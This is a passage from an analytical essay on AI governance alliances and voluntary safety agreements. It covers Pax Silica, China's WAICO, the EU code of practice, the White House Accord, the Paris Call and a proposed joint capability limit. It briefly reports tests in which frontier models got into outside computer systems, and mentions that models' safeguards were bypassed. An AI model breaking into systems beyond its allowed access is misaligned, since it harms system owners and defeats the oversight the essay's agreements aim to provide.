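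Even if all the money arrives, the fund will be small for an alliance of this size. Divided among the 24 signatories other than the United States, it comes to about $10 million each, enough for some 330 H100 chips at 2025 prices. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund started with a similar budget, but it compensated recipients for obligations they had accepted. Pax Silica's members have accepted none, so its money is more like a reward for taking part.

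Countries can get some of the benefits of Pax Silica without joining. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a commentary from the think tank ORF America, Bean notes that the second phase of Pax Pass would include countries that have not joined, such as Indonesia. The executive order behind the AI Exports Program also did not restrict sales to a fixed list of countries. Including non-members would make the Pax Pass shipping network more useful to everyone in it, but it would also remove a reason to join.

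### Whether members got chips or frontier models first

No public evidence shows that signing Pax Silica has brought a country earlier access to chips. The UAE got approval for 35,000 chips before Pax Silica existed. Saudi Arabia got an identical approval the same day, and it is not among the signatories The National listed seven months later. Countries in the middle group also stopped facing the Diffusion Rule's limits when the United States rescinded it, whether or not they later signed Pax Silica.

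In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with partners including the US government.

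Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* passes on a list of 14 of these countries from the Financial Times:

| Position before the June 2026 summit | Countries on the list |
|---|---|
| Had signed Pax Silica | Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Sweden |
| Signed at the summit | Germany, Netherlands |
| Had not signed themselves, but belong to the EU, which signed at the summit | Belgium, France, Italy, Spain |
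| Had not signed | Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |

Nine of the 14 were therefore outside Pax Silica when the summit began. Singapore, a founder, is not on the list. ORF Middle East reports that a Singaporean minister told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos, and warned against assuming that it would always get early access to frontier models. The list is an imperfect guide to American policy, because it is incomplete and a company chose these organisations partly for their security. But if membership had been an important condition for access, the list would probably look different.

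Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Officials had reportedly found ways to get around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

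The restriction was still in force when those countries met in Washington on 25 June. The administration lifted it on 30 June after a review (Brittany Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). So for more than two weeks, a founding member had no better access to these models than a country that had refused to join.

Under an executive order from earlier that month, companies can voluntarily give the US government a preview of their most capable models before any other "trusted partner" sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Other governments might get a preview next, but Pax Silica doesn't entitle them to one.

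### Why states signed anyway

Governments have mostly given general reasons for joining Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists more secure supply chains, better coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business. The Commission also argues that international cooperation will contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. It signed shortly after proposing measures to strengthen Europe's own chip industry, so it evidently does not see joining as a commitment to rely on American suppliers. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) similarly emphasises economic security and cooperation among like-minded countries.

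India's reasons are clearer because it lacks computing power. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) writes that the Diffusion Rule had made India apply for licences to buy advanced chips, while Pax Silica has so far offered access without a licence requirement. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, called joining "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States.

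The UAE and Singapore had both complained about not getting the most advanced technology, and better access to American technology is the most likely reason they joined. Both also do a lot of business with American technology companies, and the UAE has its own chip deal to protect. Lithuania has been unusually open about its motives. Its foreign minister wants the country to be a "trusted US partner" and linked chips and critical minerals to stronger defence. Lithuania is a small country that borders Russian territory, so American goodwill may be worth more to it than any of Pax Silica's listed benefits.

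A state can sensibly sign even if it doubts the benefits, because it loses so little by signing. Suppose a state loses 0.1 by signing and sees a 10% chance that signatories will later get preferential access to AI worth 5. The expected gain is 0.5, so the state signs. If members then had to give up Chinese suppliers, at a loss of 2, the same state would stay only if it put the chance of preferential access above 40%.

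As with the G7's climate club, Pax Silica's growth from seven signatories to 25 is therefore weak evidence of how much its members would give up for one another. Nothing in its declaration even stops them from also joining the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Vague benefits and the fear of being cut off

Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best available forum, but found few tangible results after the June summit and urged the administration to announce real projects by the first anniversary in December 2026. The Atlantic Council argues that countries that mine critical minerals have little reason to cooperate if members buy their raw materials and do all the profitable processing elsewhere. It recommends a fund to build refineries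 in the mining countries.

Helberg answers that Pax Silica is meant to be "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". A loose arrangement can start a project with whichever members are interested, without waiting for 25 governments to agree, but this defence would be stronger if more of the projects were under way.

Coercion by the United States is a more serious worry. A country that builds its public services on American AI becomes dependent on the United States, and Helberg himself has accused America's opponents of using dependence on their supplies as "a leash". In March 2026, three months before the order against foreign users of Anthropic's models, Bhandari argued that the United States should avoid pressing countries to adopt its technology and should assure them that it would not arbitrarily withdraw it.

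India raised the matter at the June summit. Krishnan said afterwards that American officials had mentioned that access, once provided, "will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (South Asian Herald, 2026). Helberg said the two countries were working on a structured framework for releasing advanced AI safely (Open Magazine, *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*).

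The State Department defended the order by saying that promoting American technology and protecting it are "not mutually exclusive". Helberg added that the United States was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models to keep attackers from using them against its friends and partners. This reasonably explains a short delay, and the government did lift the order within weeks. But it also means that the United States alone will decide when a risk is serious enough to cut its partners off, and India wanted protection from that.

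An oral assurance gives India little protection against losing access. The assurance would be stronger if the United States put it in writing, specified the emergencies in which it could suspend access, and agreed to give notice or compensation. In the meantime, members can limit their exposure by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model in reserve.

The Atlantic Council adds that members need to see value in Pax Silica beyond the next three years, roughly the rest of Trump's term. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration abandoned it. Pax Silica has no treaty to prevent the next president from abandoning it too.

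## The World AI Cooperation Organization: membership open to every state

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's alternative to Pax Silica, is open to any state that applies, whereas the United States chose most of Pax Silica's members for what they could supply. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

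Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the resulting 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

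China's legislature approved ratification of the organization's founding agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement needs three ratifications, so it was probably not yet in force.

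### The rules in the founding agreement

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the main terms:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Admission | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Decisions | Consensus, or otherwise two thirds of the members present and voting |
| Attendance | At least two thirds of all members |
| Budget | Annual contributions, plus income from projects and any donations the Council accepts |
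| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's written notice, with existing debts still due |

Contributions will follow the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with a separate class for the least developed countries. They may also depend on a country's wealth, so membership should be cheap for poor states. Paying this contribution is the only specific duty that Magliveras identifies.

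Each member has an equal vote, and a minority of members can sometimes be enough to pass a decision:

| Members | Fewest that must attend | Votes needed at that meeting, if nobody abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras warns that with only three members, a single vote could carry a decision. With two members present, this could happen only if one abstained, because two thirds of two votes is more than one.

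China has one of the 38 votes in WAICO, whereas the United States began with 61% of the votes in Intelsat. China will probably have far more influence than one vote would give it, because WAICO is based in Shanghai and will depend heavily on Chinese technology and perhaps Chinese money.

The low threshold for entry into force lets WAICO start quickly, but unlike the Montreal Protocol's threshold, it gives early members no assurance that large countries will take part. WAICO's members give up so little that they hardly need that assurance.

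### What China has offered and what members have received

The first reason for states to join WAICO is that it has no political test. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) promoted it as free of "ideological preconditions". CGTN also expected several tiers of membership and votes for companies, but Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions neither.

An equal seat may appeal to governments that have had little part in writing AI rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The value of that seat depends on what the organisation decides. Intersputnik, the Soviet satellite network, offered equal votes but attracted few countries.

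China has also promised practical help. President Xi Jinping announced training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system for weather warnings, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments by three specialists. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers.

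| Benefit | Announced | Delivered by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Joint work on open-source AI | Chinese companies' open-weight models, which non-members can also download |
| Computing power | A service to match buyers and suppliers, with no stated quantity | No known deliveries through WAICO |
| Money | A budget from contributions, donations and projects | No known grants |
| Courses | Training and seminars | No known WAICO courses |
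| Other projects | Regional centres and weather warnings | None known to be running through WAICO |

WAICO was less than four months old, and the foreign ministry said it was still being set up, so it is too early to call this a failure. But states had signed before they could know how much help they would get. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far seems mostly to group together AI cooperation that China already carries out with individual countries. If so, some of the courses and projects it eventually offers might have happened without it.

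The open-weight models are the most valuable of these benefits, but they give states no reason to join WAICO, because states can use them without joining. The Chinese government calls AI an international public good in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), and open-weight models are a public good in the economist's sense. WAICO could also offer help with running and adapting the models, which many poorer countries need, and limit that help to members.

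The supply of free models may not last either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese AI companies struggle to charge much for models that anyone can run. They may eventually lack the money to keep up. A member that relied on future releases would depend on these companies' finances as well as the Chinese government's goodwill.

### A study that predicted what WAICO would be like

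In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the Chinese proposal with 14 other AI governance bodies, declarations and laws. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before WAICO was founded, so they had to rely on China's stated plans.

They recorded how each body admits members and scored the breadth of its membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. To measure each body's aims, they rated its emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculated:

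orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can range from −2 to 3. A selection of their scores shows where WAICO stood:

| Body or document | Orientation | Breadth | Organisation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
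| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing organisation offered universal membership without a test of values and centred its agenda on development. Only China's 2023 initiative did so, and it was a declaration rather than an organisation. They also found that none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies made closing the AI gap between countries a central aim.

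The gap the study found is probably real but narrower than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation also scored 1 for breadth, received the top mark for development and had a positive orientation score. WAICO's position was empty only if the line for breadth is drawn between UNESCO's 1.0 and the Chinese initiative's 1.5. The study did not test whether independent coders would agree on the scores, so a half-point difference is weak evidence.

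All three of the study's predictions have held up so far. It predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and the 37 listed members include no G7 or EU country. It also predicted that the founding rules would contain no political condition, and they don't, although the Council could still turn down an applicant.

The third prediction was that WAICO would share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. These predictions were not a very demanding test, because China had already described WAICO as open and development-focused, and reports had indicated which regions the invited states came from.

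WAICO's score for organisation is now out of date. The agreement creates a secretariat and sets rules for voting, membership and finance, so WAICO would score at least four out of five. That would match the Global Partnership's score, although WAICO has not yet shown that it can run a programme.

### Kazakhstan and the value of belonging to both alliances

Kazakhstan is the only country on both SESEC's list of WAICO members and the list of 23 named Pax Silica signatories. The lists omit one WAICO member and two Pax Silica signatories, so other countries could belong to both groups.

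Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit in Washington and is due to get one of its economic security zones. Three weeks after the summit, Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also attended the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua. Neither alliance has a known rule against joining the other.

A second supplier makes a country harder to threaten. If American AI is worth 10 to a country that has no alternative, the country might make concessions worth up to 10 to avoid an American cut-off. If it could switch to a Chinese alternative worth 7, it would concede at most 3. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 makes a second supplier look more useful.

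But a country can get most of that insurance by downloading a Chinese model, without joining WAICO. It can also join later, because membership is open. That option already gives Pax Silica members some bargaining power, though not much while WAICO offers so little. Pax Silica is harder to get into, so a state that wants both has reason to accept the American invitation while it is available.

China loses little if WAICO's members also work with the United States, since the organization's main benefits are courses, advice and models that are already public. The United States risks more from dual membership, because Pax Silica's members are supposed to protect sensitive technology. It might respond by keeping dual members out of its most sensitive projects. Kazakhstan did not sign November's San Francisco Declaration, but neither did any of the other countries that joined in June, so its absence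 is not evidence of such exclusion.

If the United States instead made countries choose, it would have to offer them more than they would lose by leaving WAICO. A small offer would be enough now, but it would have to grow if China started to provide large amounts of computing power or money.

### Why some countries stayed out

Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference. Only 29 states signed at the start. The turnout was similar in 2025, when China launched the International Organization for Mediation, which handles disputes between states. Brookings' *The purpose and promise of China's International Organization for Mediation* reports that 85 countries attended that ceremony and 33 signed. China may be able to count on about 30 countries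 to join almost any new organisation it launches. If so, the 29 signatures are weak evidence that WAICO's AI benefits attracted those states.

European governments had a reason to object to WAICO's lack of a values test. Ludovika, the website of a Hungarian public university, notes that Europe prefers AI rules based on human rights, which statements about WAICO did not discuss. It attributes Serbia's decision to join to China's large investments there. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns in the CEIAS collection that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal. Open membership can therefore deter some states, because joining may look like approval of the other members' policies.

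Among the other BRICS countries, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa signed, but Egypt, India and the UAE are not on the list. India and the UAE had already joined Pax Silica and wanted American chips. India also has a border dispute with China and little reason to strengthen a Chinese-led body. These reasons probably explain why the two countries did not sign, though neither government appears to have said so.

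Southeast Asia divided in much the same way. Seven of the 11 members of its regional association, ASEAN, joined WAICO. Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, and no ASEAN country joined both. The split partly reflects which countries the United States invited, but governments may also expect that signing with the other side would hurt them politically.

Other countries may be waiting. A state that stays out can still download the models, and it can apply once it knows the membership fee and has seen what the courses are like. Magliveras describes no advantage for founders that a state would miss by joining later.

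### Whether an open organisation can obtain restraint

The case for open membership is that rules for AI will affect every country, so more governments should help write them. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members account for nearly half the world's land and population. Recent population figures put the share of people closer to 40%, which is still far more than most AI clubs cover. Guey and colleagues expect developing countries to use WAICO to agree on positions before taking them to the UN. This would give poorer countries more weight there and give China a group of regular supporters.

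However, a benefit that every member receives whatever it does gives no member a reason to restrain itself. Suppose a state gains 2 from membership and loses 6 by limiting its own AI development. A member that accepts the limit ends up with −4, while one that ignores it keeps 2. If China raised the benefit to 10, a member would end up with 4 if it accepted the limit and 10 if it ignored it, so ignoring the limit would still be better by 6. To change that, the benefit would have to depend on accepting the limit.

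A treaty open to every state can still impose strict limits. The Montreal Protocol was open to all and obtained deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, while Pax Silica selects its members and imposes no binding limits on AI. WAICO could admit every state and reserve its most valuable help for members that follow safety rules, but it would then lose some of its appeal to states that joined because it required so little of them.

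WAICO could add obligations later. Magliveras thinks it might produce binding principles without a new treaty. The 1992 climate convention is a discouraging precedent, since far fewer countries later accepted emission ceilings than had joined the convention. If all 38 WAICO members voted, any 13 could block a new rule, and a member that lost the vote could leave with a year's notice.

For now, restraint from most members would make little difference, because few of them could build frontier AI. China can, and the other members could outvote it but not easily make it comply. The agreement also doesn't cover military AI. A limit on the most advanced systems would need China's consent and probably a matching American commitment that WAICO cannot provide.

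WAICO may be more useful for making existing models safer. Blablová cites studies in which users could bypass the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter testing. Governments that use these models in hospitals or public offices would benefit from that testing, so they might support it without further reward.

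## What brings AI companies into voluntary agreements

WAICO's members are all states. Most companies that can build frontier AI are American, and since 2023 they have signed a series of agreements with governments and each other.

The participation condition applies to companies as well as states, but a company also answers to investors who want a return and to a home government that can regulate it or buy from it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes these pressures in September 2026. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI delayed its share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

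A company in this position has good reason to make promises that reassure the public and are easy to keep, but much less reason to slow down alone, because the money can move to a competitor.

### Easier compliance under the EU code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations fall into this group. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

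A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it obeys the Act. A company that refuses has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission has warned that such a company may face more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

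By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The code has a club benefit, because only signatories get the easier way to prove compliance. Joining also adds little burden, since the law applies to companies whether or not they sign. A company that leaves the code loses the easier route but faces no penalty, and Meta evidently thought it could manage without that route. Letting companies sign one chapter at a time weakened the code but gained safety commitments from xAI, which might otherwise have signed nothing.

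It is hard to tell whether the code has changed what companies do, because the Act requires many of the same things and the Commission does not publish the detailed safety reports that signatories send it.

### Self-regulation under the White House Accord

American companies had a different reason for signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They wanted to keep regulation light. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The signing came just after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside computer systems.

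Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

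The original text had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration in December. They promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

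President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. A company that broke its public promises might still face a claim under American consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices, but only if a regulator chose to act.

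In return, the companies get to police themselves for now. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the government may later turn into law, so signatories can influence the rules before anyone else. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as the accord's chief architect and reports that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. A company that helps write an agreement can make sure it is able to meet the terms.

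Lighter regulation, however, also benefits companies that don't sign. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and both benefit as much as the signatories if Congress passes no law. Suppose avoiding a strict law is worth $500 million a year to each of eight companies, the promised controls cost each signatory $100 million, and six signatures are enough to satisfy the government. The six signatories each gain $400 million, while the two that stay out each gain $500 million. This free riding is tolerable only while the controls stay cheap.

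It is too early to tell whether companies have changed their conduct, because the first deadline has not passed. Even if every company meets it, that would show little change at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety teams and used outside evaluators. A better test will be whether the auditors find serious problems and a company delays a model because of them.

### Reputation and the Paris Call

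The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, mainly offers companies a better reputation. The text recognises the need for "predictable" regulation and for legal certainty about who pays when AI causes large-scale damage, but it gives signatories no legal advantage.

In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only where it is proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read that wording as permission to continue as before. Companies and governments both promise to share warnings of serious incidents and to publish the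 non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six governments and is open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration has no shared risk limits and no penalty for leaving.

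Six of the ten companies had already accepted more detailed duties under the EU code, so the Paris Call probably cost them very little. The pattern of signatures across five agreements suggests how companies choose:

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, by 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
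| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | No | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the six companies that signed at the White House did not sign the Paris Call six weeks later. The US government had not signed it either, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. But pressure from the US government can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. A reputation as a safe developer is probably worth more to Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling AI, than to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. There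 is no sign that Google or Meta lost any customers by refusing to sign.

### What companies did after earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, seven in July and eight in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies committed to test models before release, protect them against theft, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

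Two years later, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and other researchers scored the public conduct of the companies, which by then included Apple, against these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies earned about half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The worst results were on protecting trained models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and good security is partly secret, so the real record may be better. A high score does not mean that the promise caused the conduct, because some of these companies were testing their models before 2023.

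A specific promise with a deadline seems to have worked better. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each published one in the ten days or so before the Paris summit opened. The evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies with such policies by the end of 2025. Given the timing, the deadline probably prompted at least some of these policies, though publishing a framework is a much smaller step than cancelling a model.

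This is encouraging for the accord's December and January deadlines. It also suggests that companies will meet them in the cheapest form that counts.

### Shared warnings and government contracts

Information about threats is easier to reserve for members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and worrying new abilities. If one member finds a trick that makes models give instructions for a weapon, the others can test their own models against it before attackers use it.

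A member of the Forum has to pay dues, contribute to joint safety work and admit some of its own weaknesses. If it leaves, it stops receiving the other members' warnings. Each new member makes those warnings more useful, which gives other companies slightly more reason to join. The Forum has published technical reports and helped to create a research fund of more than $10 million, but outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members exchange or whether any has prevented harm. Companies want to know about attacks, but few would accept a restriction as serious as giving up a leading model in return for warnings.

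A government could easily make joining a safety agreement a condition of its contracts with AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is small compared with their private revenue, but government work also reassures other customers. The United States has attached conditions to AI purchases for another purpose. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to charge suppliers that break those terms for the cost of replacing their models.

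Neither the accord nor the Paris Call makes government contracts conditional on signing. Withholding contracts is one of the few penalties a government could impose on a company without a new law, but it would work badly against a company the government could not do without.

### Assurance that rivals will stop too

Companies have said fairly openly that their restraint depends on their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors kept going.

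An agreement that bound all of them would solve this problem, and OpenAI has now proposed one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits, rising over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the condition for passing each limit, "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", and objects that limits that can keep moving are not limits.

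Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the reason for a joint agreement in a December interview. He believes the leading companies genuinely want to slow down, but that a company that did so alone might hand control of the technology to whoever did not, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

The companies would need a common measure of capability. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss, which is lower for better models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's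 models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, this is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and raised two main objections. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company does not mean the same as 0.8 at the other. A company close to the limit could also easily cheat by switching to code that is harder to predict, which would make its model look weaker than it is.

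The second objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic prefers to compare several measures and suggests having outside evaluators work inside the companies.

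These objections are strong, but they are about how to measure a limit, not whether to have one. Several measures would be harder to game than one, and an evaluator with access to both companies could run the same hidden test on both models. The exchange was still useful because two close competitors published figures they had kept private for years.

The leading companies have discussed a joint limit, but so far they have not agreed to one or shown that they can keep one. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer, and a company that broke the limit would lose only its reputation. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. Such a pause is better evidence of willingness than a declaration, but it does not bind other companies. A pact between two American companies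 would also leave out Google, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer.

### Competition law

A joint limit could also be illegal. American and European law generally forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict production or hold back better products, and an agreement not to train stronger models might count as either. Safety is a weak defense in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

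The attitude of the government in power matters too. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the Trump administration wanted, and the Justice Department opened a competition investigation. It closed the case a few months later without charges. AI companies with a good safety argument might also avoid charges, but their lawyers would have to warn them that they could be investigated.

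There are good reasons for antitrust laws. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies that met in private to set safety standards could likewise agree to do as little as possible.

Agreements on testing and warnings carry much less antitrust risk, because each company can still sell what it likes. The Frontier Model Forum and the accord mostly keep to testing and warnings. A White House meeting does not itself protect the participants from antitrust claims, even though the officials at December's meeting included Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, in 2025. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known and approved of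 it.

Congress has given companies some legal protection when they cooperate. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used this in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Another law lets companies that register a joint research venture limit any damages to the harm they caused, instead of the usual three times that amount. The accord provides no legal protection of this kind, which would be a club benefit because only participants in the approved agreement would have it. Offering it would also let the government insist on outside monitoring in return.

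### The Windfall Clause

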